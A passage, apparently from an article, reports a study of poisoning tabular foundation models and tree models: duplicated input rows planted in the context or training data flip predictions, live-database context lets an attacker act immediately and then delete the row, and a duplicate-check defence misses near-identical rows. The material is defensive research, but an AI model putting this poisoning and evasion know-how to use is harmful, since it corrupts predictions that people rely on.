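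Alparslan warns against reading too much into the figures for the three trained models. He left them out of the statistical tests and chose the datasets because both foundation models performed well on them, so the percentages don't show whether trained models in general are easier or harder to poison than foundation models. All the models ran with default settings, and more strongly regularised ones, such as forests with larger leaves, might change their predictions less often. CatBoost and the foundation models had similar averages but differed greatly on some datasets. On two, one copy changed more than half of CatBoost's predictions and almost none of the foundation models', while on two others the foundation models were much more vulnerable.

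Timing is a clearer difference. A poisoned row affects a tree only after someone retrains it, which leaves time to check the data. A foundation model that reads its context from a live database uses the row for the next prediction, and the attacker can delete it afterwards. Alparslan recommends logging the context of each prediction and checking it for exact duplicates of the input. In the study, this check found every poisoned row and flagged about 2% of clean inputs. It would miss a poisoned row that is similar but not identical to the input.
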